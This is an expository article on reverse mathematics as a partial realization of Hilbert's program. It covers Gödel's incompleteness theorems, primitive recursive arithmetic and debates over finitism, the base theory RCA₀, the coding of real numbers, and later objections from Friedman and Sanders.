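# Reverse mathematics and the partial realization of Hilbert's program

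## Hilbert's program, Gödel's theorems and the idea of a partial success

Reverse mathematics is a branch of mathematical logic in which researchers work out which axioms a theorem needs. Mathematicians ordinarily derive theorems from axioms. In reverse mathematics, they also assume a theorem and derive an axiom from it, which shows that the theorem cannot be proved from weaker axioms. In *From foundations to applications*, Eastaugh (2026) traces the field to a 1974 talk by the logician Harvey Friedman and credits much of its growth in the 1980s and 1990s to Stephen Simpson and his students and collaborators.

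In the early 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert (1862–1943) proposed to justify the use of the infinite in mathematics by reasoning that never relies on the infinite. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, announced in 1930, showed that no such justification can cover all of mathematics. Simpson (1988) argued in *Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program* that such a justification can still cover a substantial portion of mathematics, and that reverse mathematics helps to identify which portion.

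### The dispute over the infinite

During the nineteenth century, Karl Weierstrass rid calculus of infinitely small quantities by restating claims about them as claims about finite ones. Analysis still relied on the infinite in other ways, since a real number such as √2 corresponds to an infinite sequence of fractions, and proofs routinely refer to all real numbers at once. Georg Cantor's set theory went further and treated the collection 1, 2, 3, … as a finished object whose size can be compared with those of other infinite collections. Philosophers call this the actual infinite, in contrast to the potential infinite of a process that can always continue another step.

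Then contradictions appeared. The best known concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself exactly when it is not. Bertrand Russell found that this contradiction could be derived in the system in which Gottlob Frege had tried to derive arithmetic from logic. Hilbert (1926), in *On the infinite*, called the effect on mathematics "downright catastrophic". The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer concluded that a claim that something exists has no meaning without a construction of the thing, and that the law of excluded middle (either a statement or its negation holds) fails for infinite collections. This radical view is called intuitionism. In 1921 Hermann Weyl, Hilbert's former student, sided with Brouwer in a paper on the "new foundational crisis" of mathematics.

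In *The Foundations of Mathematics*, Hilbert (1927) complained that taking excluded middle away from the mathematician would be like taking the telescope from the astronomer. But he conceded to his critics that nothing in nature corresponds to the mathematician's infinite. In the 1926 paper, he observed that matter consists of atoms, that energy comes in quanta, and that Einstein's theory of gravitation permits a universe of finite size. Any justification for using the infinite therefore had to come from within mathematics. According to Mathematics Today's *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (2026), Brouwer remarked in 1927 that, without the consistency proof Hilbert had promised, "nothing" had yet been secured on Hilbert's own terms.

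### Real and ideal statements

Hilbert began with the part of mathematics he considered beyond dispute. Its objects are strings of strokes, such as 11 for two and 111 for three. The equation 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 means that 11 followed by 111 is the same string as 111 followed by 11, as anyone can see. Finitary (or finitistic) reasoning is reasoning about individual numbers and finite strings, and never treats an infinite collection as a completed whole.

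The boundary between finitary and non-finitary statements can separate statements that a working mathematician would see no difference between. Hilbert took p to be the largest prime then known, which has 39 digits, and considered the statement that there is a prime between p + 1 and p! + 1. This is finitary because "there is" abbreviates a very long but finite list of alternatives: p + 1 is prime, or p + 2 is prime, and so on up to p! + 1. The weaker statement that there is some prime greater than p, taken by itself, is not finitary, because the list it abbreviates has no end.

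A finitist can accept the general statement that a + 1 = 1 + a, reading it as a promise to verify the equation for any given numeral. Its negation would be that some numeral is a counterexample, and Hilbert held that this has no finitary meaning, since nobody can try out all numbers. Within finitary mathematics, then, one cannot argue that the equation either always holds or has a counterexample. The familiar laws of logic therefore fail there, and analysis is impossible without them.

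Hilbert's remedy was to supplement the "real" statements, which have finitary content, with "ideal" statements, which have none but keep logic simple. Mathematicians had made similar additions before. Algebraists added √−1 to the ordinary numbers so that every polynomial equation would have roots, and geometers added points at infinity so that any two lines in a plane would meet. Hilbert's only condition was that someone prove that the ideal statements produce no contradiction among the real ones.

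### The program in three steps

Simpson restates the program as three tasks, and makes each one precise enough to test.

The first task is to identify the finitary part of mathematics. Hilbert gave examples but never an exact definition. Simpson follows the philosopher William Tait in identifying finitary reasoning with primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a system without the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". In PRA, one defines a function by giving its value at 0 and a rule for getting its value at n + 1 from its value at n. Multiplication, for example, can be defined from addition in this way. One then proves equations about such functions by induction.

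The next step is to turn infinitary mathematics into a formal system. A formal system consists of a precise language, a list of axioms and rules of inference, such that a machine could check whether a string of symbols is a correct proof. A small example has the axioms ¬(0 = t + 1) and t + 0 = t for every numerical term t, and a single rule that lets one infer B from A and "if A then B". A system is consistent if it has no proof of both a statement and its negation. For a system containing elementary arithmetic, this is equivalent to having no proof of 0 = 1, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

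Simpson chooses second-order arithmetic, written Z₂, as the big system. Its language has two kinds of variable, one ranging over the natural numbers and one over sets of natural numbers. Besides the usual laws of addition, multiplication and induction, Z₂ has comprehension axioms. For each property that the language can express, a comprehension axiom states that the numbers with that property form a set. For instance, the property "n is twice some number" gives the set of even numbers. Z₂ allows every expressible property, including those whose definition refers to all sets of numbers. Restricting which properties may define a set gives weaker systems, called subsystems of Z₂. A set of numbers can encode an infinite sequence of fractions and hence a real number, so Z₂ can also express statements about real numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics*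 (2024), Hilbert and Paul Bernays already developed a substantial fragment of analysis in an ancestor of Z₂ in 1939. Simpson adds that a stronger choice, even the standard axioms of set theory, would not affect the argument.

The remaining task is to prove by finitary means that the big system is consistent. Reasoning about strokes can apply to a theory of infinite sets because a formal proof is itself a finite string of symbols, whatever its formulas purport to be about. Consistency is the claim that no such string is a correct proof ending in 0 = 1. Hilbert compared it to the irrationality of √2, the claim that no pair of numerals a, b satisfies a² = 2b².

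### Three classes of sentence

A consistency proof would achieve more for some statements than for others, depending on their logical form. Logicians classify sentences by their quantifiers, and three classes come up throughout the subject.

| Class | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Π⁰₁ | For every number x, A(x), where a calculation settles A(x) for each x | For every x, x + 1 = 1 + x |
| Π⁰₂ | For every number x there is a number y such that A(x, y), where a calculation settles A(x, y) for each pair | For every x there is a prime y greater than x |
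| Π¹₁ | For every set X of numbers, B(X), where B has quantifiers over numbers only | Every non-empty set of numbers has a least member |

A single counterexample refutes a Π⁰₁ sentence, and a finite calculation can verify the counterexample. The consistency of a formal system is also a Π⁰₁ sentence, since it means that no string is a proof of 0 = 1. A Π⁰₂ sentence is false if some x has no suitable y, but a search for y would then never end, and there may be no finite calculation that shows that no y exists. A Π⁰₂ sentence has finitary content when it comes with a finitary function that computes y from x. For the sentence that every number x has a prime y greater than it, Euclid's proof provides such a function, since it is enough to test the numbers up to x! + 1.

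### From consistency to truth

Hilbert claimed that a finitary consistency proof would not only calm fears of contradiction but also turn infinitary proofs of general arithmetical theorems into finitary ones. His example in the 1927 lecture was Fermat's last theorem, then unproved, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ when p is greater than 2. Zach gives the general argument in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*. Let T be the infinitary system, and suppose that T proves the Π⁰₁ sentence "for every x, A(x)".

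1. Take any particular number n. Since A(n) is a matter of calculation, it is either true or false, and a finitist may say so.
2. Suppose that A(n) is false. Then a finite calculation shows this, and one can write out the calculation as a formal proof in T, because T contains elementary arithmetic. So T proves not-A(n).
3. T also proves A(n), by substituting n for x in the general theorem.
4. T would then be inconsistent, which the finitary consistency proof has ruled out. Hence A(n) is true.

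Each step is finitary, and n was arbitrary. The consistency proof therefore gives a finitary proof that A holds for any given number, even if the proof in T used enormous infinite sets. For Fermat's theorem, a counterexample would be four numbers that satisfy the equation, and T would prove both that they satisfy it and that they do not.

The argument does not extend to Π⁰₂ sentences. Suppose T proves that every x has a y with A(x, y), but some number n has no such y. No calculation establishes that n has none, so the second step has no calculation to write out, and T may be consistent even though it proves a false sentence.

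Logicians express the trustworthiness of a theory T by a reflection principle, the scheme "if T proves φ, then φ", with one instance for each sentence φ. When φ is 0 = 1, the instance is equivalent to the consistency of T, because 0 = 1 is false. Conversely, the four steps above show that consistency implies every instance in which φ is a Π⁰₁ sentence. Reflection for all sentences is far stronger, and by Löb's theorem a theory proves an instance of its own scheme only when it already proves φ.

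### From consistency to conservativity

Weyl objected in 1925 that Hilbert would secure "not truth, but the consistency of analysis", and asked why anyone should believe mathematics just because its formula game never ends in contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* describes the change in Hilbert's emphasis in the second half of the 1920s as the replacement of a consistency program by a conservativity program. Hilbert now likened ideal mathematics to theoretical physics, where physicists check particular consequences by experiment and do not demand that every law be testable by itself. The ideal part would be justified if it never led to a false real statement.

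In the modern sense, a stronger theory is conservative over a weaker one for a class of sentences if the weaker theory can prove every sentence of that class that the stronger one proves. The stronger theory may still prove new sentences of other kinds. One can also compare theories by their first-order parts. The first-order part of a theory is the set of its theorems that refer only to numbers. For example, the first-order part of Z₂ includes the theorem that every number greater than 1 has a prime divisor, but not the theorem that every non-empty set of numbers has a least member, because that theorem refers to sets.

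Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, works through a small case of conservativity that comes from Hilbert's own method of proving consistency. Hilbert replaced quantifiers with ideal terms. For a property A, the term εA stands for some number that has A, if any number does, and its governing axiom is "if A(t), then A(εA)" for every term t. Suppose that a proof of a numerical formula F contains just one such ideal term, and that A can be settled by calculation. We first replace εA with 0 everywhere. Each axiom about the ideal term then becomes a numerical statement, "if A(t), then A(0)", whose truth we can calculate. If all of these statements are true, F follows from true numerical statements alone. If one is false, then A(t) holds while A(0) does not. We then let k be the value of t, test the numbers from 1 to k, and replace εA with the least n that has A. Every axiom becomes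 "if A(t), then A(n)", which is true because A(n) is. In both cases, F has a purely numerical proof. The same procedure applied to a supposed proof of 0 = 1 would give a numerical proof of 0 = 1, which is impossible, so consistency follows as a special case.

Actual proofs contain many ideal terms nested inside one another, and improving the guess for one can spoil the guess for another. The method therefore needs a proof that the guessing always ends. Zach points out that later versions had to reintroduce the infinite in this proof, by using inductions that go beyond finitary reasoning.

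It is unclear how far Hilbert himself adopted conservativity as an aim. By 1928 he counted only variable-free numerical statements as real, and Zach notes that he never clearly stated conservativity for general statements as a goal, although he gave the Fermat argument that leads to it. Bernays made the point explicit in the 1930s, and from the 1950s Georg Kreisel promoted the view that conservativity had been the aim all along. Simpson's version, which uses Π⁰₁ sentences as the test, belongs to that later tradition. It seems a fair reading of what the program needed, but it is less certain that this is what Hilbert had in mind.

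### What Gödel's theorems refute

At a congress in Bologna in 1928, Hilbert announced that his collaborators Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had proved the consistency of number theory, and that they needed only an elementary lemma to complete a proof for analysis. Two years later, in Königsberg, Gödel presented the first incompleteness theorem. Von Neumann, who was in the audience, soon derived the second from it and wrote to Gödel, who had already found it. Von Neumann later showed that Ackermann's proof contained a mistake.

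The first theorem states that for every consistent formal system T with enough arithmetic there is a true Π⁰₁ sentence G that T does not prove. Gödel assigned a number to each formula and proof, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers, and constructed G to be equivalent to "no number encodes a proof of G in T". If T proved G, some number would encode the proof. A calculation would confirm this, so T would also prove that such a number exists, which contradicts G. A consistent T therefore does not prove G, and since G states exactly that, G is true.

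By the second theorem, such a system does not prove its own consistency, in the natural arithmetical formulation. The reasoning just given is elementary enough to formalize in T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it does not.

This makes the third task, proving the consistency of Z₂ within PRA, impossible. Everything PRA proves is also provable in Z₂, and Z₂, if consistent, does not prove its own consistency. Conservativity cannot be reached by another route either, because Z₂ proves some claims about finite strings that have no finitary proof. Simpson's example is the consistency of Z₁, the usual axiom system for first-order arithmetic, which has variables for numbers and none for sets. This consistency claim is a Π⁰₁ sentence. To prove it in Z₂, one forms the set of all true sentences of first-order arithmetic, shows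 by induction along a proof that every theorem of Z₁ belongs to this set, and observes that 0 = 1 does not. PRA cannot prove it, because every theorem of PRA is also a theorem of Z₁, and Z₁ does not prove its own consistency.

The earlier warning about existential statements applies if we add to Z₁ the false axiom that Z₁ is inconsistent. The resulting theory is consistent, because Z₁ does not refute the axiom, but it proves that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in Z₁, and no such number exists.

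Gödel in 1931, and Bernays in a letter of the same year, left open a possible way out for Hilbert's program, which was that some finitary methods might not be captured by the formal systems in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that since about 1934 almost everyone has accepted that first-order arithmetic captures all the methods that counted as finitary before Gödel. Craig Smoryński argued in 1977 that the first theorem alone defeats the program, because ideal mathematics proves the sentence G, which belongs to the real part, and real mathematics does not. Michael Detlefsen answered that Hilbert never needed ideal mathematics to be conservative over real mathematics, only an assurance that the two will not conflict. He may be right about Hilbert, and that would weaken Smoryński's argument. But the program would still need that assurance, and the second theorem is an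 obstacle to obtaining it by finitary means.

Gödel's theorems rule out reducing all of Z₂ to PRA, but they do not cast doubt on the other two tasks, formalizing mathematics in Z₂ and identifying finitary reasoning with PRA.

### Simpson's question

After 1931 most proof theorists still tried to justify the same mathematics but allowed methods that went beyond finitary reasoning. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of first-order arithmetic in 1936 using a form of induction stronger than any that first-order arithmetic can justify. Solomon Feferman later worked on reductions to a standpoint that accepts the set of all natural numbers as a completed whole. Simpson values such results but regards them as contributions to different programs, because finitary reasoning was the whole point of Hilbert's. He proposed keeping the finitary standard and justifying only part of the mathematics.

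He put the proposal to a largely philosophical audience on 29 December 1985, at a symposium in Washington entitled "Hilbert's Program Sixty Years Later", where Feferman and Dag Prawitz were the other panelists. He asked how much of infinitary mathematics one can develop within subsystems of Z₂ that are conservative over PRA for Π⁰₁ sentences. If a theorem has a proof in such a subsystem, then every Π⁰₁ consequence that the subsystem derives from it also has a proof in PRA, so a finitist could have established that consequence without using infinite sets.

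Gödel's theorems imply that no such subsystem can prove the consistency of PRA, because that is a Π⁰₁ sentence that PRA does not prove. They do not show how much analysis or algebra such a subsystem can prove. Finding out requires examining individual theorems, such as the existence of a maximum for a continuous function on a closed interval, and determining which sets must exist for each to be proved.

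## Choosing the standard: finitary arithmetic, the base theory and the coding of mathematics

The answer to Simpson's question depends on which reasoning one counts as finitary and which axioms one takes for granted when comparing theorems. Simpson identified finitary reasoning with PRA, and most work in reverse mathematics starts from the system RCA₀. Logicians have disputed both choices, as well as the practice of encoding all mathematical objects as numbers and sets of numbers.

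### Primitive recursive functions

Hilbert and Bernays later generalized the joining of stroke numerals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates, to operations defined by recursion. The primitive recursive functions are those that one can build from the constant 0, the successor function n + 1 and the functions that pick out one of their inputs. There are two ways to build new functions. One can feed the outputs of some functions into another, or one can take two functions g and h and define f by primitive recursion:

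- f(0, y) = g(y)
- f(n + 1, y) = h(n, f(n, y), y)

To compute f(3, y), one starts with g(y) and applies h three times. Repeating the successor function in this way gives addition, repeating addition gives multiplication, and repeating multiplication gives exponentiation:

- x + 0 = x, and x + (n + 1) = (x + n) + 1
- x × 0 = 0, and x × (n + 1) = (x × n) + x
- x⁰ = 1, and xⁿ⁺¹ = xⁿ × x

Repeating exponentiation gives a tower function, whose value at n is a stack of n twos. Its values at 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. The property of being prime is also finitary, because a primitive recursive function can return one value for primes and another for all other numbers.

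In 1928 Ackermann found a function that runs through all these operations in turn. Rózsa Péter and Raphael Robinson later simplified it to the following equations:

- π(0, x) = x + 1
- π(i + 1, 0) = π(i, 1)
- π(i + 1, x + 1) = π(i, π(i + 1, x))

Computing the values row by row gives π(1, x) = x + 2, π(2, x) = 2x + 3 and π(3, x) = 2ˣ⁺³ − 3. π(4, x) is an exponential tower of x + 3 twos, minus 3, so π(4, 1) is 65,533 and π(4, 2) has 19,729 digits.

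For each fixed i, π(i, x) is a primitive recursive function of x, but π is not primitive recursive as a function of both variables. Induction on how primitive recursive functions are built shows that for every such function f of one variable, there is a k with f(x) < π(k, x) for every x. If π were primitive recursive, then π(x, x) would be as well, so some k would satisfy π(x, x) < π(k, x) for every x. Taking x = k gives π(k, k) < π(k, k), which is impossible. Yet anyone with enough time and paper can compute π(i, x) for any given i and x by following the equations, so it is not obvious that a finitist should reject the function.

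### PRA and Tait's theses

PRA, which Thoralf Skolem developed in 1923, has a symbol for every primitive recursive function, and its axioms include the defining equations of these functions. A general statement in PRA is a formula with a free variable, such as 0 + x = x. The induction rule lets one infer A(x) from A(0) and "if A(n), then A(n + 1)". For instance, it can be used to prove 0 + x = x. The defining equation x + 0 = x gives 0 + 0 = 0. If 0 + n = n, then 0 + (n + 1) = (0 + n) + 1 = n + 1, so 0 + x = x follows by induction.

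Tait defended two theses in his 1981 paper "Finitism". One is that "the finitist functions are precisely the primitive recursive functions" (quoted in Schirn and Niebergall 2005, *Finitism = PRA?*). The other is that the finitist theorems are exactly the Π⁰₁ sentences that PRA proves.

Tait's argument in *Parson's Thesis?* (2005) begins with the idea that a number n is in essence a number of repetitions. Given an operation and a starting object, one can apply the operation n times and get a definite result. Tait takes this to be part of what "number" means, so it needs no proof, and therefore neither does the claim that the equations of a primitive recursion define a function. Here he departs from Hilbert, who based finitary knowledge on the intuition of concrete signs. In *Remarks on finitism* (2002), Tait calls iteration "a creature of reason".

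The "finite" in "finitism" then restricts the operation to finite objects, such as numbers and strings. Induction satisfies this restriction. Given a proof of A(0) and a method for turning any proof of A(n) into a proof of A(n + 1), one can prove A(n) by repeating the method n times, and a proof of a numerical equation is a finite calculation. Tait (1999), in *Goedel Theorem*, describes the result as reasoning about an arbitrary number rather than about all numbers.

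Bernays suggested to Gödel in 1970 that functions like Ackermann's are finitary, since one can see that the procedure for computing them always yields a value. Each row of Ackermann's function is defined from the previous row by primitive recursion. Tait answers that this supposed insight is a proof with its details left out. To know that row i + 1 has a value at x, one must know that row i has a value at every argument that might come up. The proof therefore starts from a whole function and repeatedly applies an operation that turns one function into another. A function on all numbers is an infinite object. Tait argues that "what can be proved ought to be proved", because otherwise the boundary of finitism would depend on personal intuition.

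Schirn and Niebergall reply that a primitive recursive function is also an infinite object if one regards it as a set of infinitely many pairs. They argue that, for Hilbert, a function sign was only shorthand for a procedure applied to a given numeral. They concede that the primitive recursive functions might be a useful reconstruction of the finitist ones. This is probably enough for Simpson, who needs only a formal system whose individual proofs a finitist can check and accept.

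Hilbert himself may not have drawn the line at PRA. He and Bernays called "finite" a methodological guideline and said that it gave no precise dividing line. Zach pointed out that Hilbert had endorsed as finitist some results whose proofs need more than PRA. In *Finitism and primitive recursive arithmetic*, Tait (2021) conceded that he had overstated his case about Hilbert, but Tait's argument about what finitism ought to mean does not depend on the historical claim.

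### Wider and narrower standards

Kreisel thought PRA too restrictive. In papers from 1958 and 1970, he identified finitist provability with provability in first-order Peano arithmetic (PA, also called Z₁). Part of his evidence was that Hilbert had discussed Ackermann's function in 1926. According to Tait, however, Hilbert regarded the function as finitary only relative to a system of types that are not finitary.

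A later result supports both positions to some extent. Feferman and Strahm studied the "unfolding" of a formal system, which is roughly everything that someone who accepts the system ought also to accept. The unfolding of a basic finitist arithmetic has the same strength as PRA. Adding the Bar Rule, which permits induction along an ordering once one has shown that it has no infinite descending sequence, raises the strength to that of PA. Much of the disagreement between Tait and Kreisel is thus about whether a finitist may use such a rule.

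In *Two (or Three) Notions of Finitism* (2010), Ganea derives finitary arithmetic from two principles about strings, one for replacing symbols and one for counting them. These principles justify the lower elementary functions, which grow no faster than polynomials. Ganea suggests the Kalmár elementary functions as a strict upper bound. These are built by forming sums and products of any given length, starting from addition and a subtraction that gives 0 when the result would be negative. They include exponentiation and any stack of exponentials of fixed height, but not the tower function, because the height of its stack varies.

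Tait considers any such limit arbitrary, since it permits repetition for some operations on finite objects and forbids it for others. But the Kalmár functions are a natural class. Herbert Enderton, in the message Tait was replying to in 2005, cited a 1963 theorem by Robert Ritchie that they are exactly the functions whose running time is predictable, in a technical sense. Friedman (1999), in *Hilbert's program and RCF*, questioned the need for any single limit. He argued that if the aim is to justify mathematics by unimpeachable methods, a weaker justifying theory gives a stronger result, and PRA is only one point on a scale. He conjectured that even Fermat's last theorem has a proof in EFA, an arithmetic far weaker than PRA that has exponentiation but not the tower function.

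These choices affect what Simpson can claim. Under Kreisel's standard, the reducible part of mathematics would grow considerably, to include everything provable in ACA₀, a subsystem of Z₂ whose axioms guarantee the existence of every set of numbers definable by quantifying only over numbers. Friedman showed in 1976 that PA proves every statement about numbers that ACA₀ proves. ACA₀ also proves the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which states that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence. If one stops at the Kalmár functions, the reducible part shrinks. PRA proves the consistency of EFA, a Π⁰₁ sentence that EFA does not prove, so systems as strong as PRA would no longer qualify and one would have to start with weaker ones.

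Simpson considered a smaller change, admitting the Ackermann function, in the section of his 1988 paper headed *Answers to Some Possible Objections*. He replied that this would not significantly enlarge the class of reducible theorems. His reply is plausible because many of the theorems that fail his test are equivalent to the characteristic axioms of ACA₀, which is much stronger than PRA with the Ackermann function added. Simpson also pointed out that the wider recursions Hilbert discussed in 1926 belonged to a mistaken proof of the continuum hypothesis, Cantor's conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets of real numbers, and that they do not meet Hilbert's own criteria for finitism. The reply works against modest extensions of PRA, but Simpson has to rely on Tait's argument to answer Kreisel.

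### The axioms of RCA₀

Comparing theorems also requires a base theory, in which one proves that a theorem and an axiom are equivalent. Hilbert's axioms for geometry without the parallel postulate are an early example. They prove neither the parallel postulate nor the Pythagorean theorem, but they prove that each implies the other. A base theory that proved both statements would trivially prove them equivalent, so the base must be weak, yet strong enough to carry out the argument from the theorem to the axiom. Simpson's project adds another reason to keep the base weak. If the base proved a Π⁰₁ sentence that PRA does not prove, so would every system built on it.

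The standard base theory is RCA₀, short for "recursive comprehension axiom". "Recursive" is an older word for "computable", and the subscript indicates restricted induction. RCA₀ has three groups of axioms.

- **Basic arithmetic.** These axioms include n + 1 ≠ 0, the recursion equations for addition and multiplication given above, and the rule that m < n + 1 exactly when m < n or m = n.
- **Σ⁰₁ induction.** A Σ⁰₁ formula has the form "there is a number y such that θ(n, y)", where a calculation settles θ for each n and y. If such a formula φ holds of 0, and φ(n) always implies φ(n + 1), then φ holds of every number.
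- **Recursive comprehension.** Suppose that φ(n) is a Σ⁰₁ formula, that ψ(n) is a Π⁰₁ formula, and that the two hold of exactly the same numbers. Then there is a set whose members are the numbers n for which φ(n) holds.

The condition in the comprehension axiom guarantees an algorithm for membership. To decide whether n belongs to the set, one alternates between searching for a number y that verifies φ(n) and searching for a counterexample to ψ(n). The first search succeeds if n belongs to the set, and the second succeeds if it does not, because ψ(n) is then false. Conversely, by a theorem of Emil Post, every computable set has definitions of both kinds. The formulas may also mention sets that one already has. For example, from a set X one obtains the set of all n such that 2n belongs to X, even if X is not computable.

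RCA₀ proves the existence of more sets than one might expect of a system so close to PRA. One can decide by calculation whether π(i, x) = z, and RCA₀ proves that the set of triples (i, x, z) satisfying this equation exists. It does not prove that such a z exists for every i and x. The natural proof is by induction on i, with the hypothesis that for every x there is a z with π(i, x) = z. This hypothesis is Π⁰₂, so Σ⁰₁ induction does not cover it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the computable functions that RCA₀ proves to have a value for every input are exactly the primitive recursive ones, and RCA₀ is conservative over PRA for Π⁰₂ sentences.

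Friedman's first base theory, presented in 1974, had induction for every formula of the language. It proves everything PA proves, including that the Ackermann function always has a value, so Simpson could not have used it. Friedman weakened the induction axioms in 1976, and a 1983 paper by Friedman, Simpson and Rick Smith was the first to print RCA₀ in its present form.

### Coding numbers and sequences

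Since RCA₀ has the same language as Z₂, one must encode everything other than natural numbers and sets of them. The first step is to code a pair of numbers as the single number (a, b) = (a + b)² + a. For example, (2, 3) becomes 25 + 2 = 27. To decode 27, one takes the largest square that does not exceed it, which is 25. Then a + b = 5, so a = 27 − 25 = 2 and b = 5 − 2 = 3. This always works because a is too small for (a + b)² + a to reach the next square.

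An integer is a pair (m, n) that stands for m − n. Many pairs stand for the same integer (both (0, 17) and (17, 34) stand for −17), so one takes the pair with the smallest code. The integers 1 and 2 are (1, 0) and (2, 0), with codes 2 and 6. A rational number is a pair consisting of an integer and a positive integer, again with the smallest code. So ½ is the pair (2, 6), whose code is (2 + 6)² + 2 = 66.

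The code of a real number is a sequence of rational numbers q₀, q₁, q₂, … that converges at a fixed rate, meaning that qₙ differs from every later term by at most 2⁻ⁿ. For √2, qₙ can be the largest multiple of 2⁻ⁿ whose square is at most 2, which gives 1, 1, 1.25, 1.375 and so on. The sequence is the set of all pairs (n, qₙ). The rational number 1 has code 18, so the set for √2 contains (0, 18) = 324, (1, 18) = 362 and one number for each later term.

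Different sequences can converge to the same real number. RCA₀ is too weak to select one representative for each, so two codes x and y count as equal if their terms xₙ and yₙ never differ by more than 2⁻ⁿ⁺¹. There is also no set of all real numbers, since its members would be sets. One can express "x is a real number" in the system only as a property of a set x. But a single set X can code an infinite sequence of sets, whose i-th set consists of all m such that (i, m) belongs to X. This lets one state theorems about sequences of real numbers.

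### What RCA₀ proves, and its computable model

RCA₀ proves the usual algebraic laws for natural, rational and real numbers. It also proves that nested closed intervals whose lengths shrink to zero have a point in common. The intermediate value theorem follows: a continuous function that is negative at 0 and positive at 1 is zero somewhere in between. If the function is zero at some rational number, the theorem holds. Otherwise, one repeatedly halves the interval, computing the value at each midpoint accurately enough to see its sign and keeping the half where the sign changes.

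No algorithm decides in general which of the two cases holds, but classical logic allows us to assume in the proof that one of them does. Constructive mathematicians reject that step. RCA₀ is therefore not a formalization of constructive mathematics, even though its axioms assert the existence only of sets computable from given ones.

RCA₀ also proves that the real numbers are uncountable, in the form that every sequence of real numbers omits some real number. Cantor's diagonal argument works here because one can compute the omitted number from the sequence.

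One can see the limits of RCA₀ by interpreting its language in the model REC, where number variables range over the ordinary natural numbers and set variables range over only the computable sets. The basic axioms and induction hold in REC because its numbers are the ordinary ones. Recursive comprehension holds because the two searches described above compute any set whose existence it asserts. Every theorem of RCA₀ is therefore true in REC. One such theorem is that the real numbers are uncountable. It is true in REC, even though REC contains only countably many real numbers, because no computable sequence lists all the computable real numbers.

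RCA₀ therefore cannot prove any statement that is false in REC. In 1949 Ernst Specker constructed a computable, bounded, increasing sequence of rational numbers whose limit is not computable. This sequence has no limit in REC, so RCA₀ does not prove the basic theorem of analysis that every bounded increasing sequence converges.

### Objections to the coding and to the base theory

A mathematician might object that nobody thinks of √2 as a set beginning with 324 and 362. Simpson replied in 1988 that the coding in set theory, the usual foundation, is just as arbitrary, since it defines 0 as the empty set and n + 1 as the set consisting of n and all the members of n. He added that one could introduce special variables for real numbers and other objects conservatively, that is, without changing what the system proves about numbers and sets. The codes would then appear only in the proof of conservativity.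 This answers the objection that coding is cumbersome, but it leaves open whether a theorem and its coded version need the same axioms.

Friedman raised a different doubt in December 1999, on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. Logicians commonly argue that much abstract mathematics cannot belong to a conservative extension of PRA, because its theorems, added to RCA₀, imply the axioms of ACA₀ or stronger systems, which prove the consistency of PRA. Friedman objected that this argument depends on RCA₀. A system that does not include RCA₀ might accommodate abstract mathematics naturally and still be conservative over PRA for Π⁰₁ sentences. Working mathematicians may never need the full comprehension axioms that logicians attribute to their work.

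The theory of real closed fields shows how this is possible. It has variables for real numbers but none for natural numbers or sets. One of its axiom schemes states that every bounded, non-empty collection of reals definable in its language has a least upper bound. In RCA₀, the statement that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a least upper bound implies all the axioms of ACA₀. The corresponding scheme does not make the theory of real closed fields similarly strong, and Friedman reported that even EFA proves the theory consistent. The theory covers Euclidean geometry and, for each positive degree, proves that every complex polynomial of that degree has a root. But without variables for natural numbers, it cannot state this for all degrees at once.

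Simpson (1999), in a message also titled *Hilbert's program and RCF*, answered that the theory covers much less mathematics than the systems he had used, but he thought Friedman's results might lead to a form of reverse mathematics with neither a base theory nor coding. Friedman had not found a system of the kind he described for abstract mathematics in general, and he was trying to prove his suspicion that none existed. Friedman's doubt does not affect Simpson's positive results, since a proof in a conservative system remains a proof, but it weakens the negative claim that certain theorems lie beyond any finitary reduction, which holds only if one accepts RCA₀ as part of the background.

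Higher-order reverse mathematics tests the coding itself. Ulrich Kohlenbach introduced a base theory that adds variables for functions on the real numbers, which are third-order objects. It proves the same statements about numbers and sets as RCA₀, up to minor logical details. One can therefore state a theorem both with codes and with actual functions, and compare the axioms each version needs.

Sanders (2019), in *Representations and the Foundations of Mathematics*, found large differences between the coded versions of quite elementary theorems and the versions with actual functions. Tietze's extension theorem, for example, states that a function continuous on a closed set can be extended to a function continuous everywhere. For a certain way of presenting closed sets in the interval from 0 to 1, the coded version is equivalent to the axioms of ACA₀. The version with actual functions is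 provable in Kohlenbach's base theory alone, by a proof that distinguishes two cases.

1. Every function on the real numbers is continuous. This is consistent with the base theory, which is too weak to prove that a discontinuous function exists. The given function is then already continuous everywhere, and there is nothing to extend.
2. Some function on the real numbers is discontinuous. From such a function one can derive the axioms of ACA₀, and these are enough to prove the coded version and to transfer it to actual functions.

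In the coded version, a function may be undefined outside C, whereas in Kohlenbach's weaker version every function has a value everywhere. Sanders notes that Tietze stated two of his three theorems for functions defined everywhere, so there is a historical case for treating Kohlenbach's version as the real theorem. This would help Simpson, because the coded version seems to be beyond what a finitist can justify.

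A covering theorem can require stronger comprehension axioms when it is stated without coding. The Heine–Borel theorem for coded covers states that if an infinite sequence of open intervals covers all the points from 0 to 1, then finitely many of them already do. It is provable in WKL₀, which adds to RCA₀ an axiom about paths through infinite binary trees. WKL₀ is Simpson's main example of a system conservative over PRA. Cousin's lemma, from 1895, makes a similar claim without coding. If a function assigns a positive width to each real number from 0 to 1, and each number is surrounded by an interval of that width, then finitely many of these intervals cover the whole segment. Dag Normann and Sanders showed that, on the usual scale of comprehension axioms, a proof of this lemma requires the full strength of second-order arithmetic. That scale measures which sets and functions a proof needs,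 but a principle can require new sets without proving anything new about numbers, as the axiom of WKL₀ does.

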